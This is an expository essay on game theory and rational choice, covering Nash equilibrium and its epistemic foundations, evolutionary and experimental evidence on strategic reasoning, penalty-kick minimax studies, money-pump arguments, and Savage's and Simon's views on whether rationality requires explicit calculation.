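Someone choosing between lotteries only has to consider how likely each outcome is. In a game, the outcome also depends on what the other players do, and they may be trying to predict her choice too. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the price war described earlier, both firms cutting prices is an equilibrium, because neither would gain by going back to high prices on its own. If both kept prices high, either firm could earn more by cutting, so that is not an equilibrium.

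John Nash introduced his equilibrium concept in a one-page paper in 1950 (Giocoli 2017, *Nash Equilibrium*). His definition specifies which sets of strategies are equilibria, but not how players come to have those strategies. They might reason their way to them, learn them by trial and error, or inherit them from ancestors who did well.

### Ideal reasoners and large populations

Nash offered two interpretations of equilibrium in his doctoral thesis. In one, the players are ideally rational and know a theory that predicts what each of them will do. If a player could gain by deviating from the predicted strategy, that player would do so and the prediction would fail. So a theory that rational players can all know and still follow must predict an equilibrium. This argument assumes that there is a single prediction for rational players to find. Two drivers who meet on an unmarked road are in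 equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, and they can't work out which to choose by reasoning about payoffs.

In the other interpretation, which Nash called "mass action", large populations play the game repeatedly, with different people meeting each time. Players only need to collect information about which strategies have worked well. They don't need to understand the whole game or be capable of complicated reasoning. If the mix of strategies stops changing, every strategy still in use must be doing at least as well as the alternatives, so the mix is an equilibrium. Nash left out both interpretations when he published the theory in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

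The game theorist Ken Binmore later made a similar distinction between "eductive" processes, in which players reason about each other's reasoning, and "evolutive" ones, in which strategies spread by learning, imitation or natural selection. He did not think equilibrium itself needed an empirical defence. Butterfill notes that Binmore regards the axioms of game theory as tautologies. On that view, an economist makes a claim about the world only when she says that two particular firms are playing a particular game.

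Ariel Rubinstein, another game theorist, holds that a game model should describe a situation as the players see it, which may differ from its physical rules. He thinks game theory studies the concepts people use when they reason about conflict, and he doesn't expect it to predict what they will do. He compares economic models to fables, which can teach us something even though their stories are invented. His position is consistent, but an economist who uses an equilibrium to forecast auction bids is making a stronger claim than he does, and experiments can show that it is wrong.

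### What two reasoners would have to know

Suppose Rowena and Colin both want a prize worth 2. Each can play "hawk" (fight for it) or "dove" (give way to a hawk and share with another dove). If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury worth −4, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. The table gives Rowena's payoff first.

| | Colin plays hawk | Colin plays dove |
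|---|---|---|
| Rowena plays hawk | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| Rowena plays dove | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for Rowena to fight and Colin to give way, or the other way round. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If Colin fights with probability p, Rowena's expected payoffs are:

hawk: −1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − 3p

dove: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

These are equal when p is 1/2. The game is the same for Colin, so if both fight with probability 1/2, neither can gain by changing strategy.

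Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players would have to know for their expectations to form an equilibrium. They call the probabilities that one player assigns to the other's actions a conjecture, and a player counts as rational if she maximises her expected payoff given her conjecture. For two players, they proved that three things together are enough:

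1. Each knows both players' payoffs.
2. Each knows that the other is rational.
3. Each knows the other's conjecture.

To "know" something here means to assign it probability 1. The players don't need common knowledge, in which each also knows that the other knows, and so on without end. This surprised many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger, who had both written that game theory assumes common knowledge of the game.

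Suppose Rowena thinks there is a 30% chance that Colin will fight. Fighting is then worth 1.1 to her and giving way 0.7. Colin knows her payoffs and her conjecture, and he knows she is rational, so he is certain that she will fight, and his best response is to give way. But Rowena knows that he is certain of this and that he is rational, so she can't think there is a 30% chance that he will fight. Her conjecture is inconsistent with the three conditions, and the only pairs of conjectures consistent with them are the three equilibria.

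The second condition requires more than both players being rational. Suppose Rowena and Colin are each certain that the other will play dove, and each knows what the other expects. If each thinks the other is too timid to take advantage of this by fighting, both will fight. Both are maximising their expected payoffs, and they know the payoffs and each other's conjectures, but their conjectures don't form an equilibrium.

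The third condition is the hardest to meet. Aumann and Brandenburger describe a woman buying a car who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and therefore knows what he expects of her. They say they don't want to make too much of the story, but her knowledge comes from a record of past customers, not from thinking harder about the game. With three or more players, the players' conjectures must also be common knowledge, and any differences between their probabilities must come only from differences in information.

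Even when two players meet all the conditions, their behaviour may not look much like an equilibrium, because only their conjectures about each other have to be in equilibrium. If Rowena and Colin each expect the other to fight with probability 1/2, either action is rational for both of them. Neither has to toss a coin to decide, and they may both fight and get hurt.

Aumann and Brandenburger don't claim that players go through the steps of the proof. Players can reach an equilibrium by accident, without knowing much at all. Aumann and Brandenburger describe their framework as a language for stating what players do and believe: "Not 'why,' not 'should,' just what." Their theorem shows that knowing certain things would be enough for an equilibrium, but not that anyone has reached one by reasoning.

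### Hawks, doves and lizards

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used the hawk-dove game in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species often settle disputes without serious injury. In their model, the payoffs are changes in an animal's expected number of offspring. Each animal inherits its strategy and meets others at random, so p is the share of hawks in the population.

| Share of hawks | Hawk's average payoff | Dove's average payoff |
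|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

When hawks are scarce, they leave more offspring than doves and become more common. When they are too common, they injure one another and leave fewer. The population moves towards half hawks and half doves, although no animal has a conjecture about any other. The animals would do better if they were all doves, with an average payoff of 1 each, but a hawk born among them would do better still.

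The process also affects which equilibrium comes about. Two people who could talk beforehand might agree that Rowena will fight and Colin will give way. A single population of animals can't reach that equilibrium if they can't tell which of them is in Rowena's position. If they can tell, for example by which animal got to the disputed place first, selection can lead to a convention that the owner fights and the intruder retreats. The prize and the harm from injury are the same in both cases, so they are not enough to predict the outcome.

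The side-blotched lizard shows that selection need not settle at an equilibrium. Its three types of male beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so each type spreads when the one it beats is common. Orange-throated males, for instance, lose to yellow-throated ones because they can't closely guard all the females in their large territories. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively tracked the three types in California from 1990 to 1995. Blue-throated males were common in 1991, orange ones took over in 1992, yellow ones had spread by 1994, and blue ones were common again by 1995.

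Suppose the gain from a win is the same for all three types, the loss from a defeat is also the same for all three, and a type gets nothing against its own. The equilibrium is then a third of each. In the standard model of selection, the population spirals in towards this mix if the gain is larger than the loss, spirals outwards if the loss is larger, and cycles indefinitely if they are equal. A forecast of a third of each type every year could match the average over several years but be wrong in each of them.

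### Guessing what others will guess

Rosemarie Nagel (1995) tested how far people reason about one another, using a game in which everyone can, in principle, reach the equilibrium by reasoning. Groups of 15 to 18 people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the group's average won a prize. Two-thirds of the average can't be more than 66.7, so no one has a good reason to guess higher than that. If everyone realises this, no one should guess above 44.4, and so on. Ten rounds of this reasoning lower the limit to 1.7, and only zero, the equilibrium, survives every round.

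In the first round, the average guess was about 37, and nobody chose zero. Many guesses were near 33 or 22. Someone would guess 33 if she thought the others would choose at random, with an average of 50, and 22 if she thought the others would guess 33. Economists call these level-1 and level-2 reasoning. The winning number was near 25, so level-2 players did far better than they would have by guessing zero, the equilibrium. Over the four rounds, guesses moved down towards the equilibrium.

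The guesses alone don't show what steps people took. A player might first rule out all guesses above 66.7, then assume that the others would choose at random from what remained. She would expect an average of 33 and guess 22, as a level-2 player would. To separate such rules, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford had 88 people play 16 two-person guessing games in a 2006 study, in which the rules led to different guesses. Each game allowed hundreds of guesses. Forty-three people made exactly the guess that one of the rules required in at least seven of the 16 games. Of these, 20 followed level 1, 12 level 2, three level 3, and eight the equilibrium. None of the 43 followed the rule of first eliminating bad guesses.

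Crawford (2006), in *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, concludes that most systematic departures from equilibrium in these games came from people who understood the game and wanted to win, but had an oversimplified picture of the other player. This conclusion covers the half of the participants whose guesses were easiest to classify, and it's harder to say what the others were doing. Still, it suggests that people who don't reach equilibrium may still be maximising their expected payoff.

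### Bargainers who never looked ahead

Johnson, Camerer, Sankar Sen and Talia Rymon looked for more direct evidence of reasoning. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002), pairs of people took turns making offers as they bargained over a sum that shrank with each refusal, from about $5.00 in the first round to $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third. If the third offer failed, both got nothing.

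Backward induction means working out the last round first. If the game gets that far, the first player can offer almost nothing and keep about $1.25. In the second round, the other player must therefore offer her $1.25, which leaves him with $1.25. So in the first round, she can offer him just $1.25 and keep $3.75. In general, the equilibrium offer is the second-round sum minus the third-round sum.

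The average first offer was $2.11. This might mean that people failed to work out the equilibrium, or that they worked it out and thought it unfair. To separate these explanations, the experimenters had people bargain with a computer that they knew would play the equilibrium strategy, and then taught them backward induction. Offers to the computer averaged $1.84 before the lesson and $1.22 after it. Fairness to other people can't explain why untrained players offered a computer so much more than it would have accepted. The 27-cent drop from $2.11 to $1.84 probably owes something to fairness, but Crawford points out that playing against the computer also removed any doubt about what the opponent would do.

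The experimenters had hidden the three sums in boxes on a screen and used Mouselab to record which ones people opened. According to Crawford, 19% of the untrained players never looked at the second-round sum and 10% never looked at the third. On average, players spent 60–75% of their looking time on the first-round sum and only 5–10% on the third. After the lesson in backward induction, which did not cover how to search, players mostly started with the last round and worked back. Untrained players who looked ahead more made offers somewhat closer to the equilibrium, but the relationship was weak.

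Crawford uses these results to answer Gul and Pesendorfer, who think economic theories should be tested only against choices. Suppose someone offers $1.25 because it is a quarter of $5.00, without opening the other boxes. Her offer matches the equilibrium. If the third-round sum rises to $2.40, the equilibrium offer falls to 10 cents, but she will still offer $1.25. An economist who had a record of what she looked at could have anticipated this before the sum changed. An economist who saw only her choices could have found the same thing by testing several third-round sums, but would have had to think of running that test.

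Players trained in backward induction have good reason to offer an untrained player more than the equilibrium amount of $1.25 if they expect that player to reject $1.25. Johnson and colleagues found that when trained players bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11.

Larger prizes don't remove the difficulty. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2026) analysed more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Three contestants in turn spin a wheel once or twice, trying to get the highest total without going over a dollar. The first should consider both opponents when deciding whether to spin again, but many seem to have considered only their chances of beating the next one. Contestants' choices improved over the decades. They rarely play twice, so they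 probably learned from watching the show.

### Penalty kicks

Professional footballers get far more practice than game-show contestants. In a penalty kick, the ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper can't wait to see where it is going. Each player wants to be unpredictable, but most kickers shoot better to one side. In *Professionals Play Minimax*, Palacios-Huerta (2003) calls this the kicker's natural side. He collected data on 1,417 penalties, mostly from the Spanish, Italian and English leagues, and calculated how often the kicker scored.

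| | Goalkeeper goes to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper goes to kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to weaker side | 58.30% | 94.97% |
| Kick to natural side | 92.91% | 69.92% |

In equilibrium, the goalkeeper must make both kicks equally good. If he goes to the kicker's weaker side with probability g, then:

58.30g + 94.97(1 − g) = 92.91g + 69.92(1 − g)

This simplifies to 25.05 = 59.66g, so g is 41.99%. The kicker must make the goalkeeper indifferent between the two dives, and the same method gives a 38.54% probability of kicking to the weaker side. The actual figures were 42.31% for goalkeepers and 39.98% for kickers.

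The theory also implies that each player should do equally well on both sides, and that his previous choices should not predict his next one. Palacios-Huerta tested this on 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers with at least 30 penalties each. Only three of the 42 had success rates that differed between sides at the 5% significance level, and chance alone would produce about two. He also found no pattern in the order of their choices, whereas people who try to be random in the laboratory usually switch too often. Marginal Revolution's *Maradona Plays Minimax* (2021) reports that Palacios-Huerta later got the same results for Diego Maradona's career penalties.

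Nobody supposes that the players solved the equation. Palacios-Huerta thinks they "act instinctively and intuitively as if they were programmed" to play correctly, after years of practice. They also study their opponents, and many keep written records of them. Such study would be enough to push them towards the equilibrium. If goalkeepers went to each side equally often, kicks to the natural side would score 81.4% of the time and kicks to the weaker side 76.6%. Kickers would notice and favour the natural side, and goalkeepers would then start going there more often. The equation can therefore predict the choices of people who never use it, as with Friedman's billiard player.

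The tests of individual players are weaker evidence than they look because they use so few kicks. One kicker scored 93% of the time on his weaker side and 69% on the other, but with only 40 kicks the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Kenneth Kovash and Steven Levitt criticized earlier field studies for this problem in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (2009), and analyzed much larger datasets from baseball and American football. They found that pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too seldom, and both switched between options too often. Those games are more complicated than a penalty kick, so their payoffs are less certain, but the players were also highly paid professionals with strong incentives to choose well.

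Researchers also disagree about whether footballers can use their skill in a different game. In 2008, Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij had professionals play card games for money in a laboratory, including one with the same structure as a penalty kick. They reported that the footballers played close to the equilibrium and that students did not. John Wooders reanalysed the data in 2010 and found that footballers who played a card too often in the first half of the session tended to play it too seldom in the second. This made their overall frequencies look closer to the equilibrium than their play was at any given time. In the same year, Levitt, John List and David Reiley reported that footballers, poker players and bridge players did not follow the equilibrium in similar laboratory games. If they are right, the footballers have learned how to take and save penalties, but not a general method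 for being unpredictable.

In the centipede game, two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passing. Backward induction implies that the first player should take the larger share immediately. Palacios-Huerta and Volij found that chess players did this more often against other chess players than against students, but Levitt, List and Sally Sadoff found no systematic difference. The chess players in the second study were good at backward induction in a game where one player's gain was the other's loss. People who pass in the centipede game may therefore be able to work out the equilibrium but expect the other player to pass too.

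### First play and new games

A forecaster can often ignore how players think if the players have repeated the same game many times, get clear feedback and face opponents who punish mistakes. Crawford remarks that with enough experience in a stable environment, even amoebas usually converge to an equilibrium. But Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring attention and strategic behavior in games with private information*, found only modest movement towards equilibrium over 40 trials. Their participants often didn't look at payoffs they needed to work out the equilibrium, and more practice is unlikely to help players much if they don't know what information they are missing.

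People playing a game for the first time have no experience of it to learn from. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2013) argues that forecasting an equilibrium in such a game therefore means assuming that people reason their way to it, and that the reasoning required is often too complex to be plausible. The paper mentions the signs on trucks that read "If you can't see my mirrors, I can't see you." Drivers would not need the sign if they routinely considered what other drivers could see.

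A model of the steps people take can then predict choices better than an equilibrium can. In Nagel's game, the equilibrium is zero whether the target is two-thirds of the average or half of it. But an economist who expects people to take one or two steps will predict lower guesses when the target is half, because the level-1 guess falls from 33 to 25 and the level-2 guess from 22 to 12.5. Nagel's first-round averages were about 37 for two-thirds and 27 for half.

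Even the labels on the options can matter. In experiments by Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller, one person hid a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A and A, and another person had one chance to find it. In equilibrium, both should choose each box a quarter of the time, since the letters don't affect the payoffs. But hiders favoured the third box, perhaps because it seemed inconspicuous, and seekers favoured it even more, a pattern that could not have been predicted from the payoffs alone.

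Tracking what people look at helps predict where they will depart from equilibrium. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (1998), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, hid the payoffs of matrix games and let people look them up one at a time. People whose searches differed from the pattern that equilibrium analysis suggests were also more likely to make choices that departed from equilibrium. Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, used a broader kind of process data. Two people had a few seconds to divide a sum that only one of them knew, and a machine-learning program used their early offers and demands to predict which pairs would fail to agree. These predictions were about as good as predictions based on the size of the sum, and predictions that used both were better.

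Machine learning can also predict choices in unfamiliar games without any record of how people searched. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 matrix games, and it predicted people's choices better than the leading theories. They then built a simpler model to learn what the network had picked up, and found that people's ability to reason about others and respond well depended heavily on how complex the game was. An economist who measures how many steps of reasoning people take in one game therefore can't assume they will take the same number in a harder one.

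## Does rationality require thinking in the way the theory calculates?

Few of the people in the experiments described so far calculated expected utilities. Whether they should have depends on whether the theory is a method for making choices or only a standard for judging them. Many of Cokely and Kelley's students chose in line with expected value without calculating it, and one who did try to multiply got an answer that favoured the worse option.

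In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) says his postulates can be read either as predictions about how people or animals behave or as a "logic-like criterion of consistency". He was interested in the second reading. It is logically inconsistent for a cook to believe both that all her eggs are good and that one of them is rotten, but logic doesn't specify which mental steps she should follow.

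### A buyer who pays to end up where she started

The best-known argument for meeting such a criterion is the money pump, a series of trades that exploits someone whose preferences go round in a circle. Such preferences can come from a rule that looks sensible. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, imagine someone who consults three experts and follows the majority on each pair of options. The same thing can happen to a woman who ranks three cars on three features and prefers whichever car is better on two of them:

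| | Comfort | Reliability | Fuel economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Car B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Car C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Suppose a woman prefers car A to car B, B to C, and C to A. She owns A and would pay at least $50 to trade her car for one she prefers. A dealer offers her C for A plus $50, and she accepts. He then offers her B for C plus $50, and finally A for B plus $50, and she accepts both offers. She now has the car she started with and $150 less.

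In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends every axiom of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind, including independence, which many people violate. Suppose someone facing Allais's 100 tickets prefers the 10% chance of $5 million (tickets 90 to 99) to the 11% chance of $1 million (tickets 90 to 100), but would also prefer a certain $1 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. She starts with the 11% chance and pays $100 to exchange it for the 10% chance. The dealer draws a ticket and tells her only whether its number is above 89. If it isn't, she wins nothing and has lost $100. If it is, she has a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, and she pays another $100 to exchange it for a certain $1 million. Either way, she gets what her original option would have paid, minus the fees.

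The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the victim treats every trade as if it were her last. If the car buyer looked ahead, she would see that accepting B leads to buying back A. She would rather have C, so she would stop after the first trade.

A cleverer dealer can still exploit her. He asks for $50 to let her keep A and end the dealing. If she refuses, he will offer her B for free, and if she turns that down, she can choose between C and A, also for free. She knows that she would choose C at the end, and that she would therefore take B when he offered it. Refusing to pay means getting B, and she would rather have A and be $50 poorer. So she pays, although she could have kept A for free by declining B and C. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* defends a money pump that works on people who look ahead. It assumes that they would choose rationally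 at every point they could reach by rational moves, and that they trust themselves to do so.

In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) doubts that even this makes cyclic preferences irrational in general. The buyer could keep her preferences but act against them at the crucial moment, or change them temporarily. Thoma also argues that the buyer's ranking of the cars can't explain why losing the money is bad, because every car in it is worse than some other. On Thoma's account, the loss is bad because it frustrates more basic desires, such as wanting money for other things. She concludes that only people who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations have to avoid cyclic preferences. Many people do want that, especially if they make long-term plans, but rationality doesn't require everyone to.

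### What the pump doesn't require

Even if the money pump works against everyone, it supports only a limited conclusion. In *Winning isn't enough*, Jesse Clifton and Anthony DiGiovanni (2024) argue that such arguments show only that you are open to a sure loss if your behaviour can't be modelled as maximising expected utility for some probabilities and utility function. It doesn't follow that you should decide by multiplying utilities by probabilities, or that the probabilities that fit your choices must be the ones you believe.

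Suppose the car buyer gives up counting features and always takes the more reliable car. She now prefers B to C, C to A, and B to A. Utilities of 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for A fit these preferences, and no series of trades she would pay for can bring her back to the car she started with. She has done no arithmetic, but on the behaviourist reading that Okasha favours for normative purposes, she does everything the theory requires. A buyer who always took the *less* reliable car would be equally safe from the dealer, so avoiding the money pump does not guarantee choosing well.

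Clifton and DiGiovanni also describe a method that openly departs from the standard formula but still avoids sure losses. Someone who uses it gives a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Roughly, she rejects a plan if another plan does better at every probability in the range, and picks freely from the rest. Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is between 30% and 60%, and someone offers her two bets, one after the other:

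| | Rain | No rain | Expected value at 30% | Expected value at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | win $55 | lose $45 | −$15 | $15 |
| Second bet | lose $45 | win $55 | $25 | −$5 |
| Both bets | win $10 | win $10 | $10 | $10 |

She may refuse either bet, since each has a negative expected value somewhere in her range. But refusing both would mean giving up a guaranteed $10, so she rejects that plan at the start.

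This works only if she remembers the plan. In the discussion under *Winning isn't enough*, a reader asks what happens if she works everything out afresh at each step. After refusing the first bet, she could look at the second on its own, find that she may refuse it too, and lose the $10. According to the reply, she must also rule out any choice that would have been part of a bad plan from her earlier point of view. This takes extra effort, but the rule is offered as a standard, not as the most practical method for people with limited time.

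### Why calculate, then?

Defenders of explicit calculation can accept all this and still recommend calculating. Someone comparing three cars can remember her choices and check that they are consistent. When a problem is large or unfamiliar, writing the numbers down may be her only reliable way to stay consistent.

Bell and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this reply. Patients, graduate students and doctors imagined that they had lung cancer and had to choose between two treatments. When the experimenters gave the figures as death rates, 61% chose treatment B. When they gave the same figures as survival rates, only 37% did. The choices differed even though many participants had medical knowledge or statistical training, which might help with a choice like this.

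Bell and colleagues then show how an analyst could help a patient, Ms Jones, to choose. Imagine an urn with 100 balls. Each ball has two labels, one for what would happen to her under treatment A and one for what would happen under treatment B. On 78 of the balls, the labels can be identical, so the analyst suggests ignoring those balls:

| Outcome | A | B | A without the shared balls | B without the shared balls |
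|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies during treatment | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Survives treatment but dies within a year | 20 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Dies between one and five years later | 32 | 53 | 0 | 21 |
| Lives at least five years | 38 | 26 | 12 | 0 |

The analyst now makes A slightly worse, with 11 balls for dying during treatment and 11 for living at least five years. He makes B slightly better, with all 22 balls for dying between one and five years later. He can then ask Ms Jones the much simpler question of whether she would give up the certainty of living between one and five years for an even chance of dying during treatment or living at least five. If she would, she should choose A, because the real A is better than the version she accepted and the real B is worse than the version she turned down.

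Ms Jones has followed an explicit method based on the axioms, one of which, independence, allowed the analyst to remove the 78 balls. But she has not assigned a utility to anything, and the analyst may not have discovered what she wanted all along. Bell and colleagues doubt that people have complete utility functions in their heads, though they think constructing one as a guide can be useful. They also warn that an analyst can talk someone into a preference. For instance, Ms Jones might care whether she would later learn what the other treatment would have done for her, which the urn leaves out.

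Some decisions are simple enough for people to do the full calculation. *The Bayesian Mindset* gives the example of travel insurance that costs $10 and has a 1% chance of refunding a $500 fare. The insurance is worth $5 on average, so the traveller shouldn't buy it. The calculation takes seconds and can correct a vague feeling that insurance is prudent.

The case for calculating in *unfamiliar* problems is more mixed. A rule of thumb has no track record there, and Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that past success is a reason to trust a rule only if we expect the same causes to operate again. We might trust our intuitions about people's characters, for example, but not about share prices. But unfamiliarity also makes it hard to find the numbers for a calculation, and multiplying a badly guessed probability by a utility can produce choices that are consistent with one another but systematically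 wrong. Clifton and DiGiovanni allow that precise probabilities may be the simplest way to avoid sure losses, but they think other principles could outweigh simplicity. The case for calculating is most convincing for problems with many parts and good data, such as an insurance company setting thousands of premiums.

### Savage's omelette

Savage did not think anyone could apply his theory to a whole life. In his example, a man making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be good or rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If he doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette, there are four possible states of the world instead of two. If he also plans for a spoiled omelette, "break into bowl" becomes several acts that differ in what he does if the egg is rotten, such as making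 toast or taking the family to a restaurant.

Each new yes-or-no uncertainty can double the number of states. A dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, give 4,096 states, and 20 eggs give more than a million. Savage called the full version of this approach "Look before you leap". At its extreme, it would require a person to choose one detailed plan for the rest of his life, covering every contingency. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

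He therefore recommended using the theory only in "small worlds", simplified problems that leave out most of what might matter. He could not give complete rules for choosing one, and thought the choice might depend on judgement and experience. So even someone who does every calculation correctly must first choose a problem, and the theory doesn't tell her how. The man with the egg can forget that a guest is allergic to eggs, and his preferences among the three acts may still obey every axiom.

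In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) complains that modern followers of Savage treat Savage's theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look before you leap. All other worlds are large, and Binmore thinks they need a different theory.

### Simon's two kinds of rationality

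Herbert Simon thought that economics and psychology used the word "rational" for different things. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), he calls behaviour substantively rational if it is appropriate to a person's goals, given the conditions she faces, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Substantive rationality therefore doesn't depend on how she made the choice.

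A rational way of choosing may not lead to the best option when that option is hard to find. One of Simon's examples is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. In principle, he could find it by measuring every route. With 20 cities, there are about 61 million billion routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost two years. With 25 cities, it would need nearly ten million years. Mathematicians have since found the shortest route for some lists of tens of thousands of cities, using cleverer procedures that avoid checking every route. But telling a salesman in 1976 to take the shortest route would have been pointless if he had no feasible way to find it. He needed a procedure that found a good route in reasonable time.

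According to Simon, an expert chess player seldom considers as many as 100 lines of play before moving. The player recognises familiar patterns, searches the most promising moves, and stops on finding one that is good enough, which Simon calls satisficing. The economist Barros argues in *Herbert A. Simon and the concept of rationality* that procedural rationality sums up Simon's view better than his more famous term, bounded rationality, which served mainly as a criticism of other theories.

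Simon didn't reject formal calculation. He and his colleagues had devised a rule for factories that had to decide how much to produce. They assumed that the cost of producing the wrong amount rises with the square of the error. In a simple case with output x and uncertain demand d:

average cost = average of (x − d)² = (x − average demand)² + variance of demand

The factory can't change the variance in demand, so it should produce the average. This is 100 units if demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120, and still 100 if it is equally likely to be 50 or 150. A manager therefore needs one forecast instead of a set of probabilities. Simon claimed that the best decision in the simplified model would usually be a good one in the factory, and better than managers would make without the model, even if real costs didn't follow the formula exactly. Maximising was useful here as a technique, much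 as it is in Savage's small worlds.

### Paying for thought

Psychologists including Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed a related idea under the name resource-rational analysis. It judges a way of deciding by the quality of the choices it produces and by the time and effort it uses. The best procedure is the one with the highest value of:

expected result of using the procedure − expected cost of running it

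Suppose an exact method leads to choices worth 100 on average and takes time and effort worth 8, while a rule of thumb leads to choices worth 96 and takes time and effort worth 1. After subtracting the time and effort, the exact method is worth 92 and the rule is worth 95, so a rational person would use the rule, even though it sometimes picks a worse option.

If the stakes are ten times higher and the costs stay the same, the exact method is worth 992 and the rule 959. The exact method gains 4% of the best possible result and costs 7 more, so it is worth using only if the best possible result is more than 175. We might therefore expect a sensible person to use a rule of thumb to choose a sandwich and a spreadsheet to choose a mortgage. Experiments are needed to find out whether people's actual rules of thumb suit their problems this well.

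This approach also addresses an everyday objection to decision theory. In *Rational Powers in Action II*, a philosopher describes daydreaming on the subway on the way to work. He could have graded a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat, and at every moment he failed to compare these options. He seems to have fallen short of the theory's ideal, but he made the journey for a good reason and got to work. If comparing seats every few seconds takes more effort than a better seat is worth, a resource-rational traveller would daydream too. The philosopher anticipates a reply of this sort and isn't satisfied, because it leaves the ideal far out of human reach. He would rather replace the ideal with a theory on which people pursue goals that are not fully definite, without ranking every way of achieving them.

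Limited resources don't excuse every mistake. Simon describes experiments in which people see a random series of symbols, 70% X and 30% O, and try to predict the next one. Someone who always guesses X is right 70% of the time. Most people instead look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time, so they are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Always guessing X would take less effort and be right more often.

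#### Who decides how to decide?

A person has to compare the rule of thumb with the exact method to learn that the rule is worth 95 and the exact method 92. If the effort of comparing them lowers her payoff by 4, she ends up with 91 after choosing the rule, less than either method would have given her without the comparison. She could first decide whether the comparison is worth making, but that decision also takes effort, and so does deciding whether to make that decision.

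This regress is a serious problem for anyone who tries to use resource rationality as a method at every level, because they have to start somewhere without having decided to. It is less of a problem for resource rationality as a standard, because a person can use a good procedure without having chosen it. She may have learned it at school or by trial and error. A designer can also compare methods once for everyone. If comparing two methods takes 200 units of resources and people then use the better one a thousand times, the comparison takes 0.2 units per decision.

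This answer works best for decisions that people make repeatedly. Someone who faces an unusual problem only once has no record of how well different procedures do on it, and other people may not have one either. Even with a record, we need a reason to expect a procedure's past success to continue, and if our only reason is that such expectations have been right before, we need a further reason to expect them to be right again. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that justification has to end in principles, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, that we accept for reasons other than past success.

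#### Has expected utility come back?

A defender of the standard theory can point out that the resource-rational formula is still a rule for choosing the option with the highest expected value, except that the options are now procedures. Simon anticipated this argument and agreed that one could formally include the resources used in computation in an optimisation problem, and work out when to stop thinking. But he thought that this did not restore the old theory, because the problem was now to devise workable procedures for making reasonable choices rather than to describe the best choice.

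The defender is right that expected value still determines which procedure is best, but applying that standard to procedures instead of choices changes which choices count as rational. Suppose the car buyer who counted features saves $5 worth of effort by using her rule instead of a method that never produces cycles, and that one dealer in a thousand would exploit her for $150. The risk costs her 15 cents on average. If the two methods lead to equally good cars, she maximizes expected utility by keeping her rule, even though her preferences are circular, which violates transitivity and means that no utility function fits her choices.

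### Can one theory guide, judge and explain?

José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009) that decision theory can't simultaneously do the three jobs people want from it: guiding a person's choices, judging them, and explaining or predicting them. According to Buchak's (2009) review of the book, his case is that the formulas can't do any of these jobs until someone answers three further questions, and that the answers that suit one job make the theory unsuitable for another.

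He begins with the meaning of utility and preference. If a preference is whatever a person's choices reveal, she can use the theory to make her choices consistent. But a critic then has too little basis for judging a choice in a new situation, and the theory can't explain what caused the person's choices. If utility instead measures how good outcomes really are, a critic can judge any choice, but the person can't use facts she doesn't know when she deliberates, and those facts don't explain her behaviour either.

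Next he asks when two descriptions refer to the same outcome. The lung cancer experiment shows why this is difficult. A psychologist predicting what patients will choose has to treat "90 live" and "10 die" as different outcomes, because patients do. Someone who thinks the wording shouldn't matter has to treat them as the same outcome to say that the patients made a mistake.

Bermúdez's last question is how earlier and later choices should fit together. Suppose a woman wants to go to a bar without drinking, but knows she will want a drink once she is there. She could stay at home, or she could go and stick to her decision not to drink. Going and not drinking makes sense if we judge or explain her behaviour over the whole evening. But at the bar she has to deliberate with the preferences she has then, and Bermúdez doesn't see why they would lead her to defer to her earlier ones.

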